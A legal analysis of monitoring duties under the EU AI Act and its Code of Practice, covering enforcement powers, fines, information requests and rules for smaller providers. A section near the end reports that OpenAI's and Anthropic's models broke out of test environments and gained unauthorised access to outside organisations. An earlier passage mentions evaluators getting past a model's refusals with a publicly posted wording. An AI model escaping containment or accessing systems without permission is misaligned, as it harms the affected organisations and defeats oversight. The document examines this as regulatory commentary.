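Suppose a company offers one of the most capable models through an API and a chatbot and has not signed the Code. It analyses its traffic, follows media reports and pays two testing firms to examine the model every quarter. If it chose to explain itself through a gap analysis, the part on monitoring might look like this:

| What signatories undertake | What the company does | What it would have to explain |
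|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that can reveal whether a risk has become unacceptable | Runs classifiers on its traffic and reviews flagged accounts weekly | Whether the classifiers cover each systemic risk, and how the results reach the people who decide on safeguards |
| Taking the eleven listed methods into account | Has never gone through the list | Only whether its own methods find out enough |
| Monitoring the model in the company's own AI systems | Covers the chatbot as well as the API | Very little |
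| Free access for independent evaluators | Hires two firms, which may not publish their results | Why it learns as much from hired testers as it would from independent ones |
| Keeping track of serious incidents | Has an email address for reports and follows the media | How it would hear of an incident at a business that builds on its model |

The row on serious incidents has the most legal weight, because Article 55(1) itself requires providers to keep track of them. If the company can't explain how it would hear about an incident at, say, a bank that uses its model, it has a compliance problem under the Act as well as a gap in the comparison.

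The first row also relates to the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, though the Act gives much less detail than the Code on how to do this. The company would need to show that it identifies risks that emerge in use and acts on them. Evidence of results would probably help more than a description of procedures. For example, the company could show that its weekly reviews had uncovered a group of accounts working together on malicious software, and that it had changed its safeguards within a few days.

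By contrast, the company does not have to explain why it ignored the list of eleven methods, because only signatories have committed to taking the list into account. A sensible company would read it anyway, since the AI Office knows the list well and may ask about obvious omissions.

The company's best case for resisting concerns evaluators. Article 55(1) of the Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it, and recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" as possibilities. The company could argue that by hiring outside firms it already does more than the Act requires. The Commission might reply that testers who depend on the company for their fees and can't publish are more likely to miss or play down a problem. That is a fair criticism of the testers' evidence, but it doesn't make free access a legal duty.

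A company that publishes its model for download would have no logs to show, so it would have to explain what it learns from other sources, whether or not it has signed the Code.

The company doesn't have to write a Framework or a Model Report, because those documents come from the Code, but it does have to give the AI Office much of the same information in some form. It may also be able to support its case by implementing relevant technical standards, which the AI Office may take into account.

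A company could copy all of Measure 3.5 into its own policies without signing. Its gap analysis would then show no gaps in monitoring, and the Commission could hardly call the measures inadequate on paper. But paragraph 94 describes benefits for companies that sign the Code as well as adhere to it, so the Commission might not focus its enforcement in the same way for a company that hasn't signed. A company might still prefer not to sign so that it could change its policies later without appearing to break a promise.

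### Whether the guidelines bind the Commission

The guidelines don't bind providers, but they may bind the Commission to some extent. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe manufacturers, the Court of Justice considered the Commission's guidelines for calculating fines. It held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules about its own conduct and announces that it will apply them. The Commission may then depart from them in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Court took the same approach in *Kotnik* (2016), where a Commission communication on state aid to banks limited the Commission's discretion but did not bind the member states.

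These cases concerned competition law, so applying them to the AI Act is an inference. It seems reasonable, because the Commission states in the guidelines that it "will base its enforcement action" on them. For example, two signatories might have similar models and similar monitoring. The Commission might check only the first one's adherence to Measure 3.5, but ignore the second one's adherence and require it to prove its compliance with Article 55 from scratch. If the Commission gave no reason for the difference, the second company could plausibly rely on the doctrine.

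Providers that have not signed the Code might benefit too. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that providers can demonstrate compliance through alternative adequate means, and that a gap analysis is one way among others to explain those means. The Commission would need a good reason to reject an explanation just because it took another form.

But the Commission bound itself to fairly little. Its commitment to "focus" on adherence doesn't rule out examining a signatory's compliance with the Act directly. The Commission also wrote that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary" and that it may withdraw or amend the guidelines. Signatories may not be able to count on the current guidelines, since the companies in *Dansk Rørindustri* failed to persuade the Court that they could count on the Commission's earlier, lower level of fines. Guidelines also can't override the Act, so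 a promise to accept monitoring that plainly fell short of Article 55 would be legally weak.

Statements on the Commission's website are an even weaker basis. To rely on them, a company would have to invoke the protection of legitimate expectations, which requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances under EU case law. The promise of good faith in the first year was fairly precise. The general statement that the Code imposes no obligations helps interpret the Commission's position, but it doesn't specify how the Commission will treat a company's monitoring.

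### What could make the monitoring measure more binding

The most direct way to make the Code binding no longer exists. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. The Act did not define what general validity would mean for companies that hadn't signed, but they had reason to worry that the Code would apply to them. The EU removed the power in July 2026, explaining in recital 41 that such approval was not strictly necessary because codes have so little legal effect. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines still describe the power and are out of date on this point.

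Under Article 56(9), the Commission may also adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Code was ready in time, so the Commission could now use this power only if the AI Office found the Code inadequate. The common rules would be binding law for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code. For instance, the Commission could require all providers that host their own models to analyse their logs for misuse. It could not add new duties, since the rules may only implement those already in the Act.

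Since the amendment, the Commission assesses the Code under Article 56(6), but Article 56(9) still refers to a finding by the AI Office. This should make no difference, because Article 3 of the Act provides that references to the AI Office mean the Commission. It is less clear whether the date of 2 August 2025 in Article 56(9) applies only to the absence of a code or also to a finding of inadequacy. The sentence has a separate "if" for each, which suggests that the Commission can still find the Code inadequate today.

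A harmonised standard on monitoring would be voluntary, but the presumption of conformity would give companies a strong reason to follow it. A standard could also be much stricter than the Code. If it required regular analysis of logs, a company that wanted the presumption would have to do that analysis, even though logging is only an example in Measure 3.5.

A standard would also affect companies that have signed the Code, because they may rely on the Code only until a standard "is published". If the first standard covered testing before release but not monitoring, then on a literal reading, reliance on the Code would end for all four duties at once, and signatories would have no recognised way to prove that their monitoring complies. The text doesn't settle the point, but it makes more sense to read the article as ending reliance only for the duties that the standard covers, since the presumption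 is also limited to those duties.

For now, the Code is the main compliance tool. The European Commission described it in 2025 as temporary, for use until standards were ready, and was still presenting it as a way to demonstrate compliance when it last updated its questions and answers in July 2026. The 2026 amendment mentions delays in preparing standards for high-risk AI systems and adds standardisation work on those systems to Article 40, but such standards won't give model providers a presumption of conformity with Article 55.

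If the Commission asks for standards on the duties of model providers and doesn't get satisfactory ones in time, it may write common specifications under Article 41. These also give a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify that its own solutions are at least equivalent, which is a stricter test than showing that they are "adequate". A company that wants to keep its freedom over monitoring might therefore prefer the Code to common specifications.

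### Consumer law

A signatory that breaks the Code might also face a claim under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Directive 2005/29/EC), because the AI Act leaves consumer protection law in place. Under Article 6 of the directive, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided that the breach is likely to affect consumers' decisions. For example, a company might promote its chatbot subscription by saying that it follows the EU's safety code, but never publish the criteria for evaluators that Measure 3.5 requires. That commitment is firm, and anyone can check it. A commitment to "appropriate" monitoring would be much harder to verify, and a claim based on one of the eleven examples would fail because the company never committed to it. This use of the directive is untested, and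 a court would first have to accept that the Code counts as a code of conduct under the directive and that consumers care enough about it to choose one chatbot over another.

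## What the AI Office can demand and fine

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for leaving out one of the eleven monitoring methods, or even for breaking the Code, because breach of a code of practice is not among the four grounds for a fine in Article 101 of the AI Act. But a company that monitors so little that it fails to assess its model's risks may infringe Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for that. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to the AI Office's questions about monitoring.

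Article 88, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. These range from monitoring and asking questions to ordering recalls and imposing fines, though the Commission doesn't always have to use them in that order.

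### Monitoring adherence and hearing complaints

Under Article 89, the AI Office may take the "necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". It may therefore check whether a signatory took the eleven methods into account. If the signatory did not, the AI Office can raise the matter, but Article 89 provides no penalty.

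The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice for the AI Office and says the Office may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. Dialogue suits a standard as loose as "appropriate" monitoring, because the AI Office can tell a company that its monitoring seems inadequate without having to prove an infringement. But a company may agree in private to do something that neither the Act nor the Code requires, and its competitors would not know whether to do the same.

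Outsiders can prompt the AI Office to act. Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model ("downstream providers") have a right to complain, but they must identify the provision of the Act that they believe the model's provider infringed. They could cite Article 55 if the provider ignored three reports of the same dangerous malfunction, but a complaint that the provider has no bug bounty would fail because no provision requires one. The AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

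Employees may be the best source of information on a company's monitoring, because outsiders can see whether it has an incident form but not whether anyone reads the reports. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the Act.

The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its other powers to investigate.

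### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The power to request additional information matters more for monitoring, because Article 55 does not require a monitoring plan and a provider that has not signed the Code may have none to hand over. The AI Office would then have to ask for specific information, such as how many people review flagged accounts and what they found last month.

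Every question the AI Office asks must help it assess compliance with the Act. The Office can easily justify asking a signatory whether it considered the Code's eleven methods, because the signatory relies on the Code to show compliance. The same question is harder to justify for a company that never signed, which could fairly question whether its view of those methods is relevant.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

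Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine, and the Commission must issue a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, and *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) also reports that refusing a request is itself grounds for a fine.

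### Evaluations of the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself, or have independent experts do so, after consulting the AI Board. It can do this when the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It doesn't have to send an information request before investigating systemic risks.

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators' access can go far beyond an ordinary API to include the model's parameters, source code, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission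 can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. A company that analyses all of its traffic would then have to exclude the evaluators' traffic.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A testing firm that worked for the provider during that period could therefore face questions about its independence.

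An evaluation mainly provides evidence about the model, but it can also provide evidence about the provider's monitoring. For example, if the evaluators get around a model's refusals with a wording that has been on a public forum for five months, the provider will have to explain why it had not noticed. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" before it requests access, to ask about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing risk.

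The prospect of these powers was useful to the Commission even before they took effect. When Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model, IAPP quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that from August the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" that access.

### Measures, restriction and recall

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". These requests are more like orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

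- Under point (a), the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- Under point (b), it can request measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
- Under point (c), it can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Point (a) mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. Article 53 deals mainly with documentation and copyright, and Article 54 with the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU. On a literal reading, the Commission cannot use point (a) to tell a provider to improve its monitoring to comply with Article 55. The omission might be an oversight, or it might be deliberate, since point (b) deals with systemic risk separately and requires an evaluation first. Either way, a provider would have a good argument that such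 a request had no legal basis.

The Commission can use point (b) only if it first finds something worrying about the model, and poor monitoring would not be enough by itself. Monitoring also may not count as a "mitigation measure", since the Code treats it as part of analysing risk and deals with mitigations under a separate Commitment. Recital 114 supports counting it, however, because it gives post-market monitoring as an example of how providers "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. A request would be safest if it combined a mitigation with monitoring, for example a new filter for requests about malicious software and weekly checks that the filter works.

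Point (c) has no condition of its own, so the text allows the Commission to request a recall without having evaluated the model. But because the request must be proportionate, the Commission could hardly justify taking a model off the market because its provider did not analyse logs, if a request to start analysing them would solve the problem. On 11 September 2026, Regnier described the power as one for "extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

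A recall is also a poor remedy for weak monitoring, because the same staff can monitor the replacement model in the same way. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority must give its reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it.

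The implementing regulation adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that one appears at first sight to have occurred. An infringement of Article 55 is enough, so interim measures partly fill the gap in Article 93(1)(a). A company might challenge such an order because Article 101(6) empowers the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and an order to keep a model off the market seems to go beyond procedure.

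### How an offer can become binding

A monitoring method can become compulsory for one company if that company offers to use it. Before the Commission requests a measure under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

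For example, the AI Office might be considering whether to restrict a model that is good at finding software flaws. The provider offers to block certain requests, analyse its logs every day and send the AI Office a monthly summary. The Commission accepts the offer in a decision. This provider now has to analyse its logs, although log analysis is still only an example in the Code for every other signatory.

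The Commission cannot impose these commitments because they must come from the provider, though a company facing a possible recall may feel it has little choice. The case ends, but the provider loses the freedom it had under the Code to replace the method with another, unless the decision allows it.

The consequences of breaking such a commitment are not entirely clear. Article 101 covers failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and a provider could argue that it volunteered the measure without a request. The European Commission's implementing regulation mentions requested measures and binding commitments separately, which slightly supports that argument. But the regulation also allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, and the Commission could then pursue the original infringement.

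### Whether ignoring a listed method can lead to a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act;
- failed to comply with an information request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93; or
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

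The Code is not part of the Regulation, so breaking it does not fall under the first ground for a fine. The other three grounds concern a provider's dealings with the Commission.

| What the company does | Can the Commission fine it? |
|---|---|
| Considers all eleven methods and decides against a bug bounty | No |
| Signs the Code but never looks at the list | Not for that alone |
| Signs the Code but refuses independent evaluators free access | Not for that alone |
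| Tells the AI Office, in reply to a request, that it runs a bug bounty which it closed last year | Yes, for misleading information |
| Leaves a question about its monitoring unanswered | Yes, for failing to comply with a request |
| Rejects a valid request under Article 93 to start analysing its logs | Yes, for refusing a measure |
| Monitors so little that it cannot assess the risks from its model's use | Yes, if the Commission proves an infringement of Article 55 |

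A company may thus go without a bug bounty but may not lie about having one. Similarly, the Commission can fine a company for refusing to give it access, but refusing access to the independent evaluators in Measure 3.5 breaks only the Code.

Article 101 doesn't mention the Code, but the Commission could rely on the duty in Article 55(2) to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. A signatory that ignores much of Measure 3.5 arguably no longer adheres to the Code on monitoring, and if it cannot demonstrate an alternative, it infringes the Act. This argument is sound, but it doesn't make the list in Measure 3.5 binding, because the company could avoid the infringement by showing that it has good monitoring of any kind.

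### From thin monitoring to a fine

A hypothetical provider offers one of the most capable models through an API, and its only monitoring is a support inbox. From January to May 2028, a criminal group uses the model through 200 accounts to search for flaws in the software that controls power grids. A security firm uncovers the operation in June and publishes a report. To fine the provider for infringing Article 55, the Commission would have to establish several things.

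1. **Article 55 applied.** The model must have had systemic risk at the time, and the provider must have had to comply already. This should be easy to prove for a leading model.
2. **The monitoring was thin.** The Commission can ask for records, staff numbers and the messages in the inbox. The company is unlikely to dispute the facts, since a misleading answer is a separate ground for a fine.
3. **There was a systemic risk to assess.** Not all misuse meets the Act's definition. If the group could have found the same flaws with a small model that anyone can download, the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models, and the provider has a serious defence.
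4. **The provider's assessment fell short of the Act.** The Commission has to show that the provider did not adequately assess or mitigate the risk. The fact that it used none of the other listed methods is relevant evidence, but the Commission still has to explain why an inbox was not enough for this model.
5. **The provider acted intentionally or negligently.** An internal email warning that nobody was looking at API traffic would help the Commission a great deal. So would notes from a compliance dialogue in which the AI Office had raised the same concern.

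The fourth step is the most likely to cause a dispute. If two competitors had detected the same group in February by running classifiers on their traffic, the Commission could argue that an adequate assessment would have included something similar. The provider might reply that the group had split its work into harmless-looking questions, so even good classifiers would have missed it. If that is true, the missed attack is only weak evidence that the monitoring was inadequate.

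A provider that assesses nothing after release could infringe Article 55 even if nobody misuses its model. The Commission would not have to prove that harm occurred or that better monitoring would have prevented it. But a missed risk makes an infringement much easier to prove and affects how serious it looks. If the Commission cannot point to a missed risk, it would be asking a court to agree that monitoring was inadequate although nothing had gone wrong.

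The Commission bears the burden of proving an infringement in competition cases, and presumably also does when it imposes fines under the AI Act. But Article 55(2) requires providers outside the Code to demonstrate their means of compliance, so the Commission might argue that a provider that cannot do so has already failed to comply. A court might accept this as a reason to find an infringement, but be more reluctant to accept it as a reason for a large fine.

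If the group had used the flaws to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, that would have been a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to keep track of such incidents, so the Commission could ask how the provider had done so. The Commission would not have to decide how much general monitoring the duty to assess risk involves.

### The size of a fine and the effect of signing

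The ceiling is 3% of the provider's total worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 10 billion:

- 3% of EUR 10 billion is EUR 300 million.
- EUR 300 million is more than EUR 15 million, so the ceiling is EUR 300 million.

The two figures in Article 101, 3% of turnover and EUR 15 million, are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the ceiling is EUR 15 million, which would be 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of EUR 100 million. The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, not to sales in the EU or income from the model. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud services could face a very high ceiling for a model that earns little.

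These amounts are maximums, and the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and respect proportionality when it sets a fine. Three weeks of poor monitoring after a launch should draw a smaller fine than two years of it. The article also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows until a company complies, but the list of powers in the same paragraph includes only fines.

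When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Suppose two providers with similar models both miss the same kind of misuse for four months. One signed the Code, analysed its traffic, gave evaluators access and kept records, but its classifiers had a flaw. The other did none of this. The first has a strong case for a lower fine, because its efforts show that it took the duty seriously. They might even show that it wasn't negligent, in which case the Commission could not fine it.

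Article 101 does not set a discount for adhering to the Code, nor does it specify that commitments can only lower a fine. The Commission's guidelines treat adherence as a possible mitigating factor, but a signatory that promised to monitor its model and then didn't would be seeking a reduction for a promise it broke. The Commission could even use the promise as evidence of negligence, since it shows the company knew what it was supposed to do. Signing the Code without implementing it is therefore risky, although breaking the Code is not a ground for a fine.

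### Procedure and time limits

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days and can submit up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. In a dispute about monitoring, most of the useful material, such as logs, test results and meeting minutes, would probably be in the annexes.

The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. The wider file is normally open only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. If the Commission relies on comparisons with competitors, these advisers might be able to read how a rival analyses its traffic and argue that the comparison is unfair, but they couldn't tell the provider's own engineers what they had read.

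The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct is ongoing, the five years start when the conduct ends. Information requests, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart the five-year period. The overall limit is ten years, extended while a case is before the Court of Justice. In the power grid example, if the provider fixed its monitoring on 30 June 2028, the Commission would have until the end of June 2033. An information request on 1 March 2029 would move this deadline to 1 March 2034.

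A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Older models and the first year

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with Article 55, so the Commission would struggle to fine them under that article before then for how they monitor those models. It could still ask what steps they are taking to meet the deadline, though a provider might dispute how much it has to answer about duties it doesn't have to meet yet.

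The extra time applies to each model separately, so a provider with one model from March 2025 and another from November 2025 already has to comply with Article 55 for the newer one. The same team probably monitors both, so the later deadline may save the company little work.

Providers of newer models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them under Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026. A provider could argue that the general rule against retroactive penalties prevents the Commission from fining it for poor monitoring that ended before that date. That seems right, but the argument would not help a provider whose poor monitoring continued afterwards.

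### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Other reports give different dates because they describe later announcements. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that week, without naming the companies, that the Commission had used its new powers. The Commission confirmed at its press briefing on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the same number.

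Only some recipients had to answer questions about monitoring. The requests had two strands, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Soares reports that the first requests focused on how providers protect their models, allow independent external testing and carry out post-market monitoring. Virkkunen gave a similar list in a speech at a summit in Dublin in October: "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

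The requests cover post-market monitoring and independent testing, the two main parts of Measure 3.5. Article 55 mentions neither by name, but the AI Office evidently considers both relevant to whether a provider complies with the Act. Mätzler goes further and infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That wording suggests that the Code is the legal standard, which it is not.

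The requests are weak evidence that any particular company has done something wrong. Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, points out that they are requests for information, not public findings. A company that answers fully and shows that it monitors its model well may hear nothing more.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The requests followed incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that in July two of OpenAI's models, including its flagship, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies on 31 July.

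By October the talks had become more formal. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were among those made in August or were additional.

A Commission official told reporters that both providers had informed the Commission of the July incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act.

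An earlier incident supports the criticism better. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. Even if the Commission was well informed in July, it depended on OpenAI to tell it. The power to request information doesn't solve this, because the AI Office has to know enough to ask the right question.

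The monitoring rules are hard to apply to these incidents because they happened while the companies were testing their models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a company is still testing. The Commission maintains that the duties on systemic risk already apply at that stage.

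Under the Code's definition, post-market monitoring starts when a model is placed on the market, so Measure 3.5 cannot cover the escape of a model that the company has not yet released. It could apply to a model already on the market, since an escape during the company's own tests is information about what the model can do and may mean that the Model Report needs an update.

### Staff, and the absence of fines

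The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan. That is barely more than one for each provider that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU is expanding the office, and Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and expertise.

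A staff shortage probably affects enforcement on monitoring more than on some other subjects. One official can check in an afternoon whether a company has answered a request or published its criteria for evaluators. But to decide whether a company's traffic analysis is good enough for a particular model, the AI Office needs people who understand the model, the risk and what other providers do. The first fines may therefore be for refusing to answer or giving misleading information, which are much easier to prove than an infringement of Article 55.

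As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model or formally decided that one had infringed the Act.

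## What smaller providers are excused from

A small company that signs the Code may write shorter reports and organise its risk management more simply. It still has to monitor its model like any other signatory, though Measure 3.5 lets it ask the AI Office for help. The AI Act lowers the maximum fine for small companies that sell AI systems, but not for those that provide general-purpose AI models.

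### Proportionality to risk and to size

"Proportionality" has two meanings in these texts. One, in Article 56(2)(d) of the Act (in Osborne Clarke's copy), calls for risk management measures that are "proportionate to the risks", taking into account their severity and probability but not the size of the company. A company with 40,000 employees can therefore justify light monitoring if many free models surpass its own, but a company with 60 employees can't if its model finds unknown software flaws.

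Article 56(5) requires a code's "key performance indicators and reporting commitments" to reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. The final Code has no performance indicators, so this applies only to reporting commitments, which don't include looking for misuse. The provision is also an instruction to the authorities about what a code should contain, and it doesn't give a company a defence if the code contains something else.

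Recital 109 of the Act is broader. It provides that compliance should take due account of the provider's size, and that SMEs should have simplified ways to comply that don't cost too much. A small provider could cite this if the Commission asks why it has only two people reviewing suspicious accounts. But the recital comes just before those on systemic risk, so the Commission might reply that Recital 109 mainly concerns the documentation duties of all providers of general-purpose models.

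Recital (h) of the Code extends the idea to SMCs. "Simplified ways of compliance" should be possible for both groups "as proportionate"; for example, they "may be exempted from some reporting commitments". This is weak support for a company that wants to skip monitoring altogether, because the company would still have to comply in a simplified way.

### Which companies count as small

The July 2026 amendment added definitions of SMEs and SMCs to the Act by referring to two Commission recommendations. The SME limits below come from the Council of the EU (2025). The SMC limits, which are three times as high, come from a paper in which the Council discusses the Commission's definition.

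| | SME | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Fewer than 250 | Fewer than 750 |
| Annual turnover | Up to EUR 50 million | Up to EUR 150 million |
| *or* balance sheet total | Up to EUR 43 million | Up to EUR 129 million |

Headcount is the main test of whether a company is a small mid-cap (SMC). A company with few enough employees is excluded on financial grounds only if its turnover and its balance sheet total are both too high, according to the recitals reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), a Norwegian page on the recommendation. Such a company with a turnover of EUR 200 million can therefore still be an SMC if its balance sheet total is EUR 129 million or less.

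Ownership also matters, because the definition is meant to exclude companies that are small only when their owners aren't counted. If a large technology company controls a 100-person laboratory, the laboratory can't count its own staff alone. But a venture capital fund that keeps separate accounts and has a strategy for selling its stake doesn't count as linked to the company, so a start-up can take the fund's money without adding the fund's other holdings to its own figures. A company also isn't an SMC if a public body controls 25% or more of its capital or voting rights, which could rule out a state-backed AI developer.

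The limits may soon differ between EU laws. In June 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed on a wider definition of small mid-cap companies for several financial and other laws, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026). It covers companies with up to 1,000 employees and either up to EUR 200 million in turnover or up to EUR 172 million in assets. The AI Act refers to the Commission's recommendation instead, so the wider limits would not apply to it automatically.

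The European Union justified the amendment by pointing out that SMCs face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs. The amendment gave SMCs simpler technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) and lower ceilings for some fines. These changes all concern AI systems, and the amendment did not change Article 55, Article 56(5) or the fines for model providers in Article 101.

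### What the Code concedes

The Code treats SMEs and SMCs alike. Its concessions are:

- **Model Reports (Commitment 7).** They may reduce the level of detail "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints".
- **Oversight (Measure 8.1).** One member of the supervisory board may take the main responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, where a larger company would have a committee.
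- **Internal checks (Measure 8.1).** The board may assess the company's risk management itself from time to time, for example by approving its Framework assessment. A larger company would have an internal audit function or an equivalent.
- **Evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5).** They may contact the AI Office, which may help.
- **Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5).** They may ask the AI Office for help in adhering to the measure, and it "may provide support or resources".

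This list omits the reporting exemption mentioned in recital (h) because no Commitment or Measure grants one. The closest equivalent is a shorter Model Report, which must still explain why the risks are acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold.

The offer in Measure 3.5 is weak. The AI Office doesn't have to help, and the text doesn't specify whether "resources" means money, computing power or a list of qualified evaluators. The help is for "adherence", so the company still has to do the monitoring it undertook to do, even if the AI Office says it has no staff available.

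Other parts of the Code make no allowance for a provider's size, even though they are hard for a small staff to meet. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has to send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company with one incident specialist that learns of such a disruption on a Friday evening would have to report it by Sunday evening. Commitment 9 ties the resources for this work to the severity of the incident and the model's involvement, and Measure 8.2 ties the staff, money and computing power for risk management to the risks, but neither refers to what the company can afford.

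Some small companies will gain more from the exemptions based on risk. A model is exempt from the whole Commitment on security if at least one openly downloadable model is more capable. This exemption also covers an established company's outdated model. The monitoring measure has no exemption this broad. For similarly safe models, it removes only the duty to give evaluators access.

### Whether small companies should be exempt from monitoring

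The case against an exemption is that harm depends on the model, not the size of its provider. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's network is just as dangerous to the hospital if the provider has 80 employees as if it has 80,000. People who want to misuse a model also have a reason to choose the provider least likely to notice, so an exemption could draw misuse to small companies.

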